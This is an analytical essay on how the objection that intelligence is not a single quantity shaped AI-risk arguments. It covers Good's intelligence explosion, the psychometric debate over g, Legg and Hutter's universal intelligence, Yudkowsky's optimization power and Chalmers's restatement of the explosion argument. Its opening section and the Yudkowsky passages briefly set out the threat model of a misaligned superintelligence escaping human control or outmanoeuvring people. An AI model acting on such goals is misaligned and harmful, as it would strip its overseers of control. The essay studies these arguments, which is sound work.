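# How the objection that intelligence is not one thing has shaped arguments about AI risk

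## What the objection says, and what early arguments about superintelligence assumed

For more than seventy years, mathematicians, philosophers and computer scientists have warned that machines more intelligent than humans could escape human control and even cause human extinction. Psychologists, economists, cognitive scientists and other AI researchers have often objected that intelligence is not one thing. People have many mental abilities and machines have others, so "more intelligent" may mean nothing, or may mean something that poses no danger. This objection has several versions. People often confuse them, but each bears on a different part of the argument about AI risk.

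The British statistician I. J. Good gave the argument its classic form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good wrote that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early, and defined it as one able to "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Good predicted that this would lead to an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems design better AI systems, which design better ones still, until human intelligence is left far behind. The result is now usually called superintelligence, a system that far exceeds humans at nearly all mental tasks.

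The passage mentioned danger only in a proviso. The machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough" to explain how to control it. *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, by the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, keeps the proviso when quoting the passage. Alan Turing had been gloomier in 1951. *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (Wilks, 2019) quotes him as saying that if a machine can think, "it might think more intelligently than we do". According to the timeline in *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), he expected machines "to take control" at some stage.

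Turing's phrase puts people and machines on one scale. Good's definition is closer to a list, since it requires the machine to be ahead in every intellectual activity. Good also knew that in 1965 machines were ahead in speed and accuracy at routine calculation, while people were ahead in imagination. So the best-known argument for an intelligence explosion did not begin by treating intelligence as a single quantity, although Good did treat it as one ("the intelligence of man") in the sentence after the definition.

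Good's steps do not all need the same thing, which is easier to see with the argument laid out:

1. An ultraintelligent machine outdoes every human at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So the machine can design better machines than any human can.
4. Those machines can do the same in turn, and the process repeats.
5. Human intelligence ends up far behind.

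Good's machine needs only skill at designing machines to produce better successors, so a system that was superb at design and hopeless at everything else could still start the loop. Breadth matters again at the end of the argument. If "better machine" means "better designer of machines", the loop produces only better designers. To conclude that some machine will beat people at everything, one has to add the premise that good enough designers can build the other skills into what they design. That seems plausible to me, given what engineers do, but readers tend to miss the extra premise because Good included every skill in his definition at the start. The philosopher David Chalmers later noted in *The Singularity* (2010) that the ordinary form of the argument takes for granted that intelligence exists and that one can compare systems by how much of it they have, and he rebuilt the argument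 without that notion.

None of those five steps is itself a catastrophe. People who expect one add two premises: that a superintelligence could achieve its goals despite human opposition, and that it might be misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its developers or users did not intend.

### Five versions of the objection

| Version | The claim | What it counts against |
|---|---|---|
| No single ability | Minds are collections of separate skills with no common ability behind them | The premise that "intelligence" names something a machine could have more of |
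| No ranking | Minds differ along many dimensions, and nobody can place them in one order from less to more intelligent | The premise that a machine could be more intelligent than humans overall |
| No universal problem-solver | Every intelligence is specialised, so general intelligence does not exist | The premise that one machine could outdo people across all mental tasks |
| No single thing to improve | Ability depends on many parts, so no one breakthrough can raise it all at once | The premise that improvement, once under way, is fast and lifts everything |
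| Shifting meaning | The risk argument uses "intelligence" in different senses in different premises | The inference from the premises to the conclusion |

A person can accept one of these claims and reject another. Someone who thinks a mind is a bundle of unrelated skills, with no single ability behind them, can still rank one mind above another if it is better at every skill. Someone who is convinced that human minds share a common ability can still deny that any ranking covers octopuses and computer programs too, because a scale that works for people may not work for anything else.

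The claim that no one could build a universal problem-solver is the most ambitious of the five, since it covers every possible system. It is also easy to overrate, because even if no system does well at every possible problem, Good's machine only has to beat people at the things people do. Human abilities are, on this view, specialised too, so a machine with a wider set of specialities would be enough.

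One version of the objection, that there is no single thing to improve, is mostly about how fast AI would advance. If ability rests on fifty separate parts, researchers (human or artificial) have to work through them, so progress comes in pieces and other people have time to notice and respond. This version doesn't rule out a machine that far exceeds humans, because fifty slow improvements could still produce one.

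The objection that the meaning of "intelligence" shifts differs from the others because a critic can grant every premise and still reject the conclusion. Suppose "intelligence" means skill at designing machines in the premise about an intelligence explosion, and the power to outmanoeuvre people in the premise about danger. Both premises may be true, but the conclusion doesn't follow until someone shows that a system with the first ability would also have the second.

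None of the five affects the premise that a machine might be misaligned, because a narrow or lopsided system can have unintended goals as easily as a broad one.

### Three skills

A small example shows how far it is true that minds can't be ranked. Suppose every mind is scored out of ten on three skills, such as programming, persuasion and practical planning. A human scores (5, 5, 5). A machine scores (9, 2, 5), which makes it far better than the human at programming, much worse at persuasion and equal at planning.

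If we add up the scores, the machine is more intelligent, by 16 to 15, but if we count persuasion double, the human is, by 20 to 18. The answer depends entirely on the weights, and nothing about the two minds determines what the weights should be. The critics are right on this point, and anyone who says that the machine is "more intelligent" needs to explain what they are weighing and why.

A machine at (9, 8, 7) is ahead of the human on all three skills, so it scores higher overall whatever the weights, as long as none is negative and at least one is positive. Mathematicians say that such a machine *dominates* the human. If intelligence has many dimensions, some pairs of minds can't be ranked, but that alone doesn't rule out a machine that is better at everything.

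Adding skills to the comparison does make it less likely that a machine would be ahead on all of them by luck. If it had an even chance of being ahead on each skill, and the skills were independent, it would be ahead on all three one time in eight. With twenty skills, the odds would be about one in a million. But engineers do not give machines skills at random, and the odds are higher if skills rise together, so that whatever makes a system good at one tends to make it good at the others. How much skills rise together is a factual question that listing dimensions cannot settle.

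The lopsided machine, at (9, 2, 5), does not rank above the human overall, but its nine in programming might be all that Good's loop requires. If the machine is far ahead in the one skill that matters for causing harm, the lack of an overall ranking is little reassurance.

### The psychologists' dispute

Psychologists have argued for over a century about whether skills rise together in people. In *General Intelligence*, Charles Spearman (1904) compared schoolchildren's standing in classics, French, English and mathematics with their musical talent and their pitch discrimination, the ability to tell two notes apart. Every measure correlated with every other. (A correlation of 1 means that two sets of scores rise and fall in perfect step, and 0 that they have no linear relation.) Classics and French correlated at 0.83, classics and mathematics at 0.70, and the weakest pair, pitch discrimination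 and music, at 0.40. Spearman attributed this to "some common fundamental Function (or group of Functions)", which each subject uses to a different degree, along with something specific to that subject. The possibility that there is a group of functions, rather than just one, remained under discussion long afterwards.

If the theory is right and a single common factor accounts for all the correlations between subjects, the correlation between any two subjects is the product of their correlations with that factor. For any four subjects, then, splitting them into two pairs and multiplying the pairs' correlations should give the same result however they are paired. In Spearman's table, classics with pitch (0.66) times English with music (0.51) is 0.337, and classics with music (0.63) times English with pitch (0.54) is 0.340. Other sets of subjects fit less closely. Classics with English times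 French with mathematics is 0.52, while classics with mathematics times French with English is 0.47. The strict rule failed on larger and more varied data, and the statistician Cosma Shalizi (2007), in *g, a Statistical Myth*, doubts that anyone still seriously defends it.

The general factor, or g, survived. It is a statistical summary of the fact that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. In the 1930s, the American psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed separate primary abilities, such as number, memory and verbal comprehension, instead of a single general factor. Howard Gardner's theory of multiple intelligences (1983) is more radical, adding musical, bodily and social intelligences to the academic kind. Gardner used a different sort of evidence, such as prodigies, and brain injuries that destroy one ability and spare another. That evidence shows that a person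 can be strong in one skill and weak in another. It is compatible with skills being correlated across a population, which is all that g describes.

The biologist Stephen Jay Gould made a different objection in *The Mismeasure of Man* (1981). He accused psychologists of reification, meaning that they had computed a statistic and then treated it as a thing in the head. He criticised the idea of intelligence as "a single number capable of ranking all people". An essay in *The New Atlantis* extends this criticism to the ranking of digital beings and adds that g has no logical link to the judgements of human worth that people have based on it.

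Gould also held that the statistical method was bound to produce g. Deary, Cox and Hill (2021), in *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences*, call this incorrect. Shalizi, who thinks as little of g as Gould did, makes a similar-sounding claim that whenever a set of measures all correlate positively, algebra guarantees a leading factor that correlates positively with each of them. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because the method guarantees this factor only when the correlations are positive, and nothing in the method makes them positive. Scores on vocabulary and mental rotation tests could have been unrelated, or even negatively correlated if effort spent on one skill took away from the other. That they correlate positively is an empirical finding about people.

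As a pattern in human test scores, the general factor, g, is about as well established as anything in psychology. Deary and colleagues describe John Carroll's re-analysis of more than 400 twentieth-century studies, some of them by researchers who had reported no general factor. Carroll found positive correlations in every study, and in each a general factor that accounted for around 40% of the differences between people, sometimes more. When the same large group takes two different and varied batteries of tests, the general factors from the two batteries correlate highly, so g does not depend much on the particular tests used. To check whether g is only a Western trait, Russell Warne and Cassidy Burningham looked for it in non-Western countries, and Utah Valley University reports that they found it in 94 of 97 data sets from 31 countries. Scores also predict school achievement, with correlations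 as high as 0.8 between test results at age eleven and national examination results at sixteen.

The common compromise is a layered picture that goes by the name of the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model. Narrow skills sit at the bottom. Above them are broad abilities such as reasoning with new material, acquired knowledge, memory and processing speed, and at the top is g. On this picture a person does well on a memory test partly through being able in general, partly through having a good memory, partly through a knack for that particular test, and partly through luck. Both camps can find what they want here. The common factor is real as a pattern, and more than half of the variation lies elsewhere. (John Horn, the second name in the label, never believed in the top layer.)

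Deary and colleagues, who have long studied g, say outright that nobody knows what causes it. g also describes how people *differ*, so if everyone became equally able tomorrow, it would vanish without anyone becoming less clever. Shalizi ran the same sort of analysis on ten attributes of various car models and found that two factors describe 83% of the variation. The leading factor is roughly size, rising with price, weight and engine capacity and falling with fuel economy. The factors summarize cars usefully, but nobody would use them to rank a bicycle against a helicopter, and a strong g among humans gives about as little reason to place a machine on the human scale.

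### Thomson's thousand skills

A general factor does not require a general ability, and showing this takes only arithmetic. The British psychologist Godfrey Thomson had recognized it by 1914, according to *A New Lease of Life for Thomson's Bonds Model of Intelligence* (Bartholomew, Deary and Lawn, 2009).

In a hypothetical model, the mind contains 1,000 small, independent skills, so being good at one is unrelated to being good at any other. Each test draws on a random half of them, and a person's score is the sum of those 500 skills. Each skill has a one-in-two chance of being in any given test, so any two tests share about a quarter of the skills, or 250. If every skill varies equally from person to person, the correlation between two tests is the 250 shared skills divided by the 500 in each test, or about 0.5.

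Every other pair of tests will correlate at about 0.5 for the same reason. In a factor analysis of eleven such tests, a general factor will account for half of the differences in people's scores, which is more than Carroll found in real tests. Yet on average, all eleven tests will have less than one of the thousand skills in common (1,000 divided by 2 eleven times, or about 0.49).

Tests can draw on different shares of the skills. If one test uses a fraction p₁ of them and another a fraction p₂, the expected correlation is √(p₁ × p₂) (Tredoux, 2025, *A Gaggle of g's*). A demanding test that uses 80% of the skills and a simple one that uses 20% will correlate at 0.4. Because the formula is a product of one number for each test, Spearman's crosswise products match here as well. Thomson's model thus reproduces the pattern that Spearman had taken as evidence of a common function. Spearman's pupil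 Raymond Cattell, the Cattell of Cattell-Horn-Carroll, recalled feeling "something near panic" over it.

Shalizi simulated this idea on a computer, using eleven tests, the number in a widely used adult IQ battery. Each test drew on up to 500 abilities from a shared pool and up to 500 that no other test used, with both numbers chosen at random. Of the 2,766 abilities, all independent of one another, only three were used in every test. Shalizi then generated scores for 1,000 imaginary people. A single factor described 47.8% of the variance, and the data passed a standard check for whether one factor was enough. The average across a thousand new runs was lower, at 29%, but still close to the one-third or so that Shalizi gives as typical of real intelligence tests.

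Shalizi argued that a single variable may lie behind human mental performance, but that positive correlations between test scores don't favor that explanation over thousands of independent causes. He compared factor analysis to a stopped clock, which may show the right time but is no evidence of it. He did not offer the simulation as a theory of the mind, and it fits a single factor too well to be one, since the simulated scores passed a one-factor check that real test batteries fail.

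The usual rebuttal is that believers in g have other evidence. A commenter in a LessWrong discussion also titled *g, a statistical myth* found this the most convincing part of a critique by the blogger Dalliard, who pointed to genetic findings and to analyses that test a proposed structure instead of searching for one. The genetic evidence has grown since. Deary and colleagues report that a general genetic factor explained about 58% of the genetic variance across seven tests. I doubt that anyone who accepts Thomson's arithmetic needs to change their mind, though. If the small skills are partly heritable, tests that draw on the same skills will also share genetic influences, and Shalizi had already shown that Thomson's model can make g look heritable.

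Tredoux's deeper criticism is that each of the thousand skills in Thomson's model is already a small piece of general ability, because any of them can contribute to any test. Thomson has therefore divided g into pieces without eliminating it. Tredoux also objects that the model doesn't explain how hundreds of skills coordinate on a problem whose steps must come in order, which is what makes many problems hard. These are fair criticisms of Thomson's model as an account of thinking, but they do less to support Spearman. An ability made up of a thousand independent parts, each useful in many places, is "general" in a weak sense, and it is no longer a single thing that a person or machine has more or less of. Test scores can't be used to choose between the two models, because Bartholomew, Allerhand and Deary (2013) showed in *Measuring mental capacity* that they are statistically indistinguishable,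 though they imply very different things about how the brain works.

The difference between the two accounts has practical consequences for Good's argument. On Spearman's account, there might be one quantity to raise, and raising it would improve every skill that depends on it. On Thomson's, a breakthrough in one small skill changes only one of the 500 terms in a test score and barely affects the total, which supports the critic's claim that there is no single thing to improve. But anything that improved most of the thousand skills a little, such as more practice or a larger brain, would still raise every score at once, even without a common ability. A machine could therefore improve across the board without a g, if some process improved many of its skills together. A century of testing humans does not show whether AI developers have such a process.

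### When a critique has changed an argument

Chalmers cites Shalizi's essay in a footnote on whether general intelligence is real. Such a citation is decent evidence that a criticism reached the other side, but dates are much weaker evidence. Thurstone had proposed his separate abilities more than a quarter of a century before Good wrote "all the intellectual activities" in 1965, so Good could have had them in mind, but the dates alone don't show that he did. He could not have been responding to Gardner and Gould, who published in the 1980s.

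A critique changed an argument if the argument's proponents say so, cite the critique, or drop or alter a premise in response to it. Similar timing alone is weak evidence, especially in this field, because AI systems were also changing and gave everyone other reasons to revise their arguments.

Responses also differ in kind. Suppose a defender of Good's argument reads the case for "no ranking". She might rebuild the argument so that it mentions only skill at designing machines. This is a changed premise, because her argument now depends on a different fact. She might instead replace "intelligent" with "capable" and leave every inference as it was, which is changed wording. Or she might keep her argument and reply that a machine at (9, 8, 7) beats a person at (5, 5, 5) under any weights. This is a direct answer, and a good one to "no ranking", but it doesn't help against "no single thing to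 improve". If she ignores the objection or replies to an easier version of it, she has avoided it.

Changed wording is the hardest of these to spot because it can look just like a changed premise. One way to check is to replace "capable" with the original "intelligent" throughout. If the word fits everywhere and the argument is no better or worse, the critic has changed only her wording.

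## 2007 to 2008: Intelligence redefined as the power to reach goals

Psychologists had spent a century arguing over what lies behind test scores. In 2007 and 2008, a few AI researchers proposed to skip that question and define a system's intelligence as how well it reaches its goals, whatever goes on inside it. This definition suits arguments about AI risk, since a machine that is good at reaching its goals is dangerous if it has the wrong ones. It could also provide a way to compare people with machines that work nothing like them.

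Shane Legg, later a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, and Marcus Hutter gave the most exact version of this definition in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They looked for common features in ten definitions of intelligence, mostly by psychologists. They found an individual dealing with its surroundings, some notion of success, and surroundings that the individual doesn't fully know in advance and so has to learn about. They combined these features to define intelligence as an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments".

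Both authors knew the psychologists' dispute and discussed Thurstone and Gardner alongside Spearman, but their definition takes no side. They treated intelligence as the *effect* of capacities such as reasoning and planning, without requiring any particular set of them, so a mind made of Thomson's thousand unrelated skills could still get a score. They decided against an IQ-style measure because IQ only compares a person with a group. In a group of machines, some might outperform others by many orders of magnitude, and the group would change with every new model.

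### One number from infinitely many tests

The formula is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

where the sum runs over every environment μ in a set E. The symbols mean the following:

- **π** is the agent. Formally, it is a rule that takes everything the agent has observed and done so far and gives the probability of each possible next action.
- **μ** is an environment, a rule that takes the same history and gives the probability of each possible next observation and reward. Rewards are numbers from 0 to 1, and the agent's goal is to collect as much reward as it can. A game of chess, for example, is an environment that pays out for winning.
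- **V(π, μ)** is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment. Legg and Hutter admit only environments that never pay out more than 1 in total, so V also lies between 0 and 1.
- **E** is the set of all such environments that a computer program can describe. There are infinitely many.
- **K(μ)** is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The program has to run on some particular computer, which Legg and Hutter call the reference machine.
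- **2^(−K(μ))** is the weight of the environment. Every extra bit of program halves it.
- **Υ(π)** is the total, the agent's "universal intelligence".

The formula adds up the agent's results on every test that a computer could run, giving simple tests more weight than complicated ones.

Some tests have to count more than others, because equal weights on infinitely many tests can't add up to a finite total. Legg and Hutter gave more weight to simple environments because they regarded a preference for simple explanations as part of intelligence. On an IQ test, the correct next number after 2, 4, 6, 8 is 10. A more complicated formula, a fourth-degree polynomial, also fits the four numbers and gives 58, but the examiner would mark that wrong. With Legg and Hutter's weighting, agents that look for simple patterns first will score higher on average.

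Legg and Hutter illustrated the measure with Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov. Deep Blue is superb at chess, but its total score is very low because chess has little weight, since it takes a fairly long program to describe, and Deep Blue gets almost nothing in any other environment. A much simpler program would score higher. It keeps a table of which action has worked well after which observation, picks the best-looking action 90% of the time and acts at random otherwise. This program would be useless at chess, but it can exploit simple regularities in almost any environment.

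Legg and Hutter's measure doesn't count a narrow skill as general intelligence. It is much less clear how humans would score. Much of the human brain specialises in handling information from human senses, and Legg and Hutter wondered whether people would score much higher than some existing learning algorithms, which they said was hard to know without experiments. This is awkward for an argument about machines overtaking humans, because a program could conceivably score higher than a person and be no threat to anyone. Persuading officials or running a company would take a very long program to describe, so the measure gives such tasks almost no weight.

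### The choice of weights

When discussing tests for humans, Legg and Hutter called the problem of weighting different areas of performance "fundamental" and said that they would have to face it again. The machine from the earlier three-skill example shows why. It scored 9 for programming, 2 for persuasion and 5 for planning, while the human scored 5 for each. If each skill is one environment, and the shortest programs for these environments are 2, 3 and 4 bits long, in that order, then the weights are 1/4, 1/8 and 1/16. (Real programs would be far longer, but the arithmetic is the same.) With the scores divided by ten, the machine gets 0.281 and the human 0.219.

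On a different reference machine, where persuasion takes 2 bits and programming takes 3, the machine's score drops to 0.194 and the human's stays at 0.219. This reverses their ranking, although neither the human nor the machine has changed.

Legg and Hutter thought the choice of reference machine matters little, because any such machine can imitate any other by first running a translation program. Switching machines therefore lengthens the shortest description of anything by at most the length of that translator, which they expected to be small for reasonable machines. But even a short translator can change the weights a lot, because each extra bit of program length halves a weight. One bit was enough to reverse the ranking above, and twenty bits change a weight by a factor of about a million.

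The computer scientist Bill Hibbard gave an extreme example of this problem in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence* (2008). On his reference machine, the one-digit program "1" describes one chosen environment, while the programs for all other environments have to start with a long run of zeros. The chosen environment then has a weight of one half. With twenty zeros, all the others combined have a weight of less than one in a million. If the chosen environment is chess, Deep Blue scores near the top of the scale and the table-keeping program near the bottom.

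Nobody would choose such a machine in good faith, but Hibbard proposed ruling it out by describing environments in an ordinary programming language and setting a minimum program length, so that no single test could dominate. He also questioned whether simpler environments should count more at all. Simplicity is a virtue in an answer, but the environments serve as test questions, and longer programs tend to make harder tests.

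Weighting environments equally doesn't solve the problem either. Hibbard proved that if environments are finite and never return to an earlier state, and all those of the same size count equally, every agent gets the same score, even one that acts at random (a result related to the "no free lunch" theorem). In most of those environments, the past gives an agent no information about the future, so learning doesn't help. A measure of intelligence therefore has to favour some kinds of world over others, and Hibbard concluded that its usefulness depends on how well its weights reflect the world we live in. Hutter later accepted the point about reference machines. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), he and Jan Leike concluded that scores on the measure are entirely subjective because they depend on the choice of machine.

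Legg and Hutter's formula produces a ranking only after someone has chosen the weights, so it does not answer the critics who say that minds have no single ranking.

### Optimization power in bits

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Singularity Institute, a research organisation concerned with AI risk, wanted a measure for the same purpose but built it differently. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Optimization*, asked how small a target a system can hit. List all the possible outcomes and rank them by what the system prefers. Count how many are at least as good as the one it achieved. If there are N possible outcomes and n of them are at least that good, then

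optimization power = log₂(N / n) bits.

A courier who wants the shortest trip through five towns can visit them in 120 possible orders. If the courier finds the third-shortest, three orders are at least as good, so the score is the base-2 logarithm of 120 / 3, or about 5.3 bits. The shortest order scores 6.9 bits. An order in the middle of the ranking scores only one bit, because a random choice would do at least as well half the time. The measure depends only on rank, so the score is the same whether the best order saves the courier a minute or a week.

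The number of bits depends heavily, however, on what counts as a possible outcome. Suppose the list also includes five-stop trips that visit some towns twice and miss others. There are now 3,125 possibilities, all the new ones are failures, and the same courier on the same shortest trip has exerted 11.6 bits. One reader of the posts raised this problem, noting that real outcomes don't come in discrete units and that Yudkowsky needed a way to choose how to measure the space. This is another form of the problem Legg and Hutter had with weights.

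Yudkowsky thought the risk argument needed the notion of optimization power. A "powerful optimization process", he wrote, is "necessary and sufficient" for discussing an AI that could harm or benefit humanity on a global scale. Insisting that a machine is "not really intelligent" does not protect anyone if the machine then carries out a plan that kills everyone. A machine that can barely steer events towards what it prefers will do little harm or good, however clever it seems.

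Yudkowsky's complaint about IQ was different from Legg and Hutter's. In *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* (Yudkowsky, 2008), he imagined the Wright brothers designing their aeroplane with a "Fly-Q" test, standardised on the average pigeon and covering wingspan and manoeuvrability in the air. Such a test might compare pigeons well, but it would be a poor guide to building a flying machine. He added that estimates of IQ's value in the labour market describe only differences among humans, and asked how much anyone would pay a chimpanzee to run a hedge fund.

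Yudkowsky distinguished intelligence from optimization power. Evolution has hit very small targets, such as butterflies, but it needed billions of years and vast numbers of organisms. He thought human engineers with the same time and as many trials would do far better. He therefore suggested dividing optimization power by the resources used, and defined intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization", the ability to hit small targets in many different fields using few resources.

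### Ten million identical bits

Readers quickly found cases in which the number of bits did not match the difficulty of a task. A commenter signing as Toby offered two tasks that each involve writing out ten million binary digits. One requires all the digits to be the same, and the other requires them to form an MP3 file of a nice-sounding song.

Only two of the 2^10,000,000 possible sequences, all zeros and all ones, pass the first test, so passing it scores 9,999,999 bits. Far more sequences make a pleasant song, so producing one scores fewer bits. Yet composing a song is much harder than the first task, which a few lines of code can solve.

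Yudkowsky replied that producing the identical digits only looks easy because we think of a short program for it at once, without noticing any effort. A duller mind might struggle with it, and some other kind of mind might find it very easy to sing MP3s. If one could only submit random guesses to a checker, the identical digits would be the harder target. People who call the song harder are judging how *impressive* a solution is, which depends on what humans happen to find easy. Yudkowsky wanted to build the notion of impressiveness out of the more basic notion of optimization.

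This is a fair defence of the arithmetic but a weaker defence of the measure's use, since nobody solves problems by random guessing. One commenter pointed out that the identical digits would again be much easier than the song if the checker gave a graded score instead of a yes or no, because a system could then improve step by step. Toby asked for a worked example of intelligence, as opposed to mere optimization power.

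Legg had made a similar objection to the earlier post. The commenter signed only as Shane, but he mentioned his own work on defining machine intelligence, and a participant in the 2012 discussion *How to measure optimisation power* calls the point "Shane Legg's objection". Legg wrote that a tiny target in an enormous space is trivial to find if the space is smooth and slopes towards it, while a larger target in a smaller space can be practically impossible to find if the space has no structure to follow. A very simple program that nobody would call a powerful mind could therefore achieve a massive score on modest hardware.

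In reply, Yudkowsky distinguished between how hard a problem feels, how much optimization goes into solving it, and how much intelligence that takes. Deep Blue's programmers did their work once and could then win any number of games by pressing a button, but Deep Blue still had to steer each game to a win. He argued that Deep Blue's power should therefore be judged against Kasparov's, not its programmers'.

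The reply defends "optimization power" as a description of what happens in the world, but it also means that a large number of bits in one field is little evidence of a system's general capability. Yudkowsky accepted this in a comment under *Measuring Optimization Power* (Yudkowsky, 2008), where he said that he did not equate intelligence with bits of optimization in an arbitrary domain. His definition therefore depended on the words "efficient" and "cross-domain", but he had no formula for combining bits from different domains into one score, whereas Legg and Hutter had a rule for this, though a contestable one.

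### Hanson's production function

The economist Robin Hanson, on whose blog the posts appeared, criticized the word "efficient". He said that simply dividing by resources made little sense, and proposed a production function, which economists use to describe how a task's output depends on all its inputs. It can show how much output rises when only one input increases. Hanson admitted that the hard part was grouping many different tasks and inputs into a few categories, and deciding which inputs count as "intelligence".

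Yudkowsky conceded the criticism and gave his own example. One mind achieves 40 bits with a trillion computing steps, and another achieves 80 bits with two trillion. Dividing bits by steps gives both the same score. But the second mind is probably much better designed, because its 40 extra bits mean it hit a target about a trillion times smaller with only twice the computing.

Yudkowsky did not think Hanson's proposal solved the problem. Economists can add up different inputs and outputs because they have market prices, but somebody has to work out what things are worth before there can be a price. A powerful AI might also value resources quite differently. The products of thought are hard to count too, since a second copy of an essay adds almost nothing to the first. He also wanted to compare minds that have different goals without assuming what those goals are.

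The remaining claim was more modest. One mind ranks above another if it does better with the same resources; otherwise there may be no answer as to which ranks higher. Yudkowsky wrote that he might have to be content with "a partial ordering among intelligences". This gives critics who deny a single ranking much of what they ask for, but the danger remains because a partial ordering still allows a machine to rank above every human, as the machine that scored 9, 8 and 7 did.

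He also granted that nobody can measure optimization power on any real-world problem. He compared it to ideal probabilistic reasoning, which is a standard to aim at even though nobody can fully carry it out. Legg and Hutter's measure had a similar problem because it depends on Kolmogorov complexity, which no program can compute in general. In 2008, anyone who claimed that a machine was close to human intelligence in either of the new senses therefore had no measurement to support the claim.

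Hanson also asked what distinguishes optimization power from wealth and political power, which help people achieve unlikely goals too. Another commenter imagined two identical computers buried on the Moon, running the same software, of which only one has enough energy within reach to get out. That computer can affect the future far more than the other. Yudkowsky responded to such cases by defining optimization power as the ability to shape the world, and intelligence as the ability to do so efficiently with whatever resources one has. Under these definitions, a highly intelligent system might still have very little power.

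### Avoiding the objection

In *Intelligence Explosion* (2012), Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon adopted Yudkowsky's definition of intelligence as efficient cross-domain optimization, writing that it let them "avoid common objections" to the use of human-based notions of intelligence in discussions like theirs. This is rare direct evidence that people making the case for AI risk chose their wording with the objection in mind. They cited the British neuroscientist Susan Greenfield's recent commentary on Chalmers's article about the intelligence explosion. Her commentary helps explain why they used the definition, but not where it came from, since Yudkowsky had proposed it in 2008.

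But Greenfield mainly objected that the brain does not work by computation and that consciousness is crucial for values, understanding and "wisdom", according to Awret's *Introduction* (2012) to the journal issue. Chalmers, replying to his critics, likewise took her to mean that intelligence involves understanding as well as information-processing. He attributed the worry about human-centred measures to another contributor, the philosopher Daniel Dennett. He answered Greenfield that the argument still holds if "understanding" replaces "intelligence", with systems that understand more creating systems that understand more still.

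The goal-based definition is a blunter reply to Greenfield. A machine that can outmanoeuvre people is a danger to them whether or not it understands what it is doing. The definition is also a good answer to the claim that minds are only bundles of separate skills, since a bundle of skills can reach goals too.

The redefinition is much weaker on whether skill in one field carries over to others. That claim is not part of either definition, and Deep Blue scores badly on Legg and Hutter's measure because its skill is limited to chess. But both definitions make breadth part of what "intelligence" means, much as Good's did, so anyone who uses them to argue that AI is a risk has to show that a real machine would have that breadth. Someone who sees a program design excellent computer chips, calls it highly intelligent and concludes that it could also manipulate a government has assumed that the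 skill carries over. The program may have exerted a great many bits of optimization on chips and be unable to exert any on governments, and we can find out whether that is so only from evidence about the program.

Neither definition resolves the critics' objection that there is no single thing to improve. Both score results, and you can't tell from a score whether one discovery would raise it or whether that would take a thousand separate ones. Hanson would soon argue that minds made of many modules need many separate discoveries.

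## 2010 to 2012: Chalmers restates the intelligence explosion without intelligence

Legg, Hutter and Yudkowsky redefined "intelligence", whereas Chalmers, in his 2010 article on the singularity, tried to make the argument without the word. He first set out the ordinary version of the argument in full, so readers can compare the two and see what the ordinary one assumes.

The ordinary version has three levels. "AI" is at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" is as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. Chalmers argued that AI will arrive within centuries, AI+ within decades of AI, and AI++ within decades of AI+, unless something stops people or machines from using their abilities. The last step depends on his "proportionality thesis" that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate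 increase in the ability to design intelligent systems.

All of this assumes a measure that gives every system an intelligence score. Chalmers then listed reasons to doubt that such a measure exists. Some opponents hold that "there is no single thing" for it to measure. Others accept a measure for humans but deny that it applies to machines, or suspect that abilities which go together in humans don't go together in machines. He looked for an argument that would still work if these objections were right, rather than trying to refute them.

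### G and H

The replacement argument uses specific capacities and has three assumptions:

1. Some capacity, G, is *self-amplifying*. A system with more of it is better, by at least the same proportion, at creating systems that have it.
2. Humans can create a system with more G than humans have.
3. Some capacity that people care about, H, rises with G.

If all three hold and nothing intervenes, G explodes and H explodes with it. Chalmers's example of G is programming ability, and his example of H is some specific reasoning ability. Good programmers can plausibly write a program that programs better than they do, and that program can write a better one in turn.

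Suppose the best human programmers score 100 and can build a machine that scores 110. By the first assumption, a system with 10% more programming ability than those programmers can build something 10% better than they can. Their best was 110, so the machine can build a successor that scores 121, and so on.

The link between G and the ability to create G has to be tight, which Chalmers called *strict tracking*. Whenever one system has 20% more G than another, it must have at least 20% more of the ability to create G. The link between G and H can be much weaker. *Loose tracking* requires only that for any level of H, however high, some level of G guarantees it. H may barely rise for a long time, as long as it eventually reaches that level. Some abilities don't track G even loosely. Skill at noughts and crosses, for example, can't improve beyond perfect play, so it won't explode however much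 programming skill increases.

In the ordinary version, G and H are both intelligence. The third assumption then becomes "intelligence rises with intelligence", which nobody could dispute, but it can be false if G and H are different capacities. Chalmers therefore changed a premise, not just the wording, and explained why, which makes this one of the clearest cases of the objection altering the argument.

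### Forty-nine generations

If each generation has 1.1 times the G of the last, a hundredfold gain in G takes 49 generations. If a hundredfold gain in H requires a thousandfold gain in G, as in one of Chalmers's illustrations, it takes 73.

Chalmers thought diminishing returns were perhaps the most serious threat to self-amplification. A 10% gain might lead to a 5% gain, then 2.5%, and so on. The table compares that case with steady gains and with gains that shrink more slowly (10%, then a half, a third and a quarter of 10%). Each case starts at a level of 1.

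| Generation | Gain stays at 10% | Gain halves each time | Gain shrinks to a half, a third, a quarter... |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.61 | 1.21 | 1.25 |
| 10 | 2.59 | 1.21 | 1.33 |
| 49 | 106.7 | 1.21 | 1.55 |

When the gain halves each time, the total never passes about 1.21, and nearly all of the improvement comes in the first five generations. In the last column the total grows without limit, but so slowly that a hundredfold gain would take about 60 billion billion generations.

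These figures don't specify how long the process would take. For 49 generations to fit into the "decades" that Chalmers allowed between AI+ and AI++, a new generation would have to arrive about once a year. He expected the later steps to be quick because the designers would be running on fast hardware. That assumption is separate from his claims about G and H, so a critic who says there is no single thing to improve can accept all of those claims and still dispute the speed.

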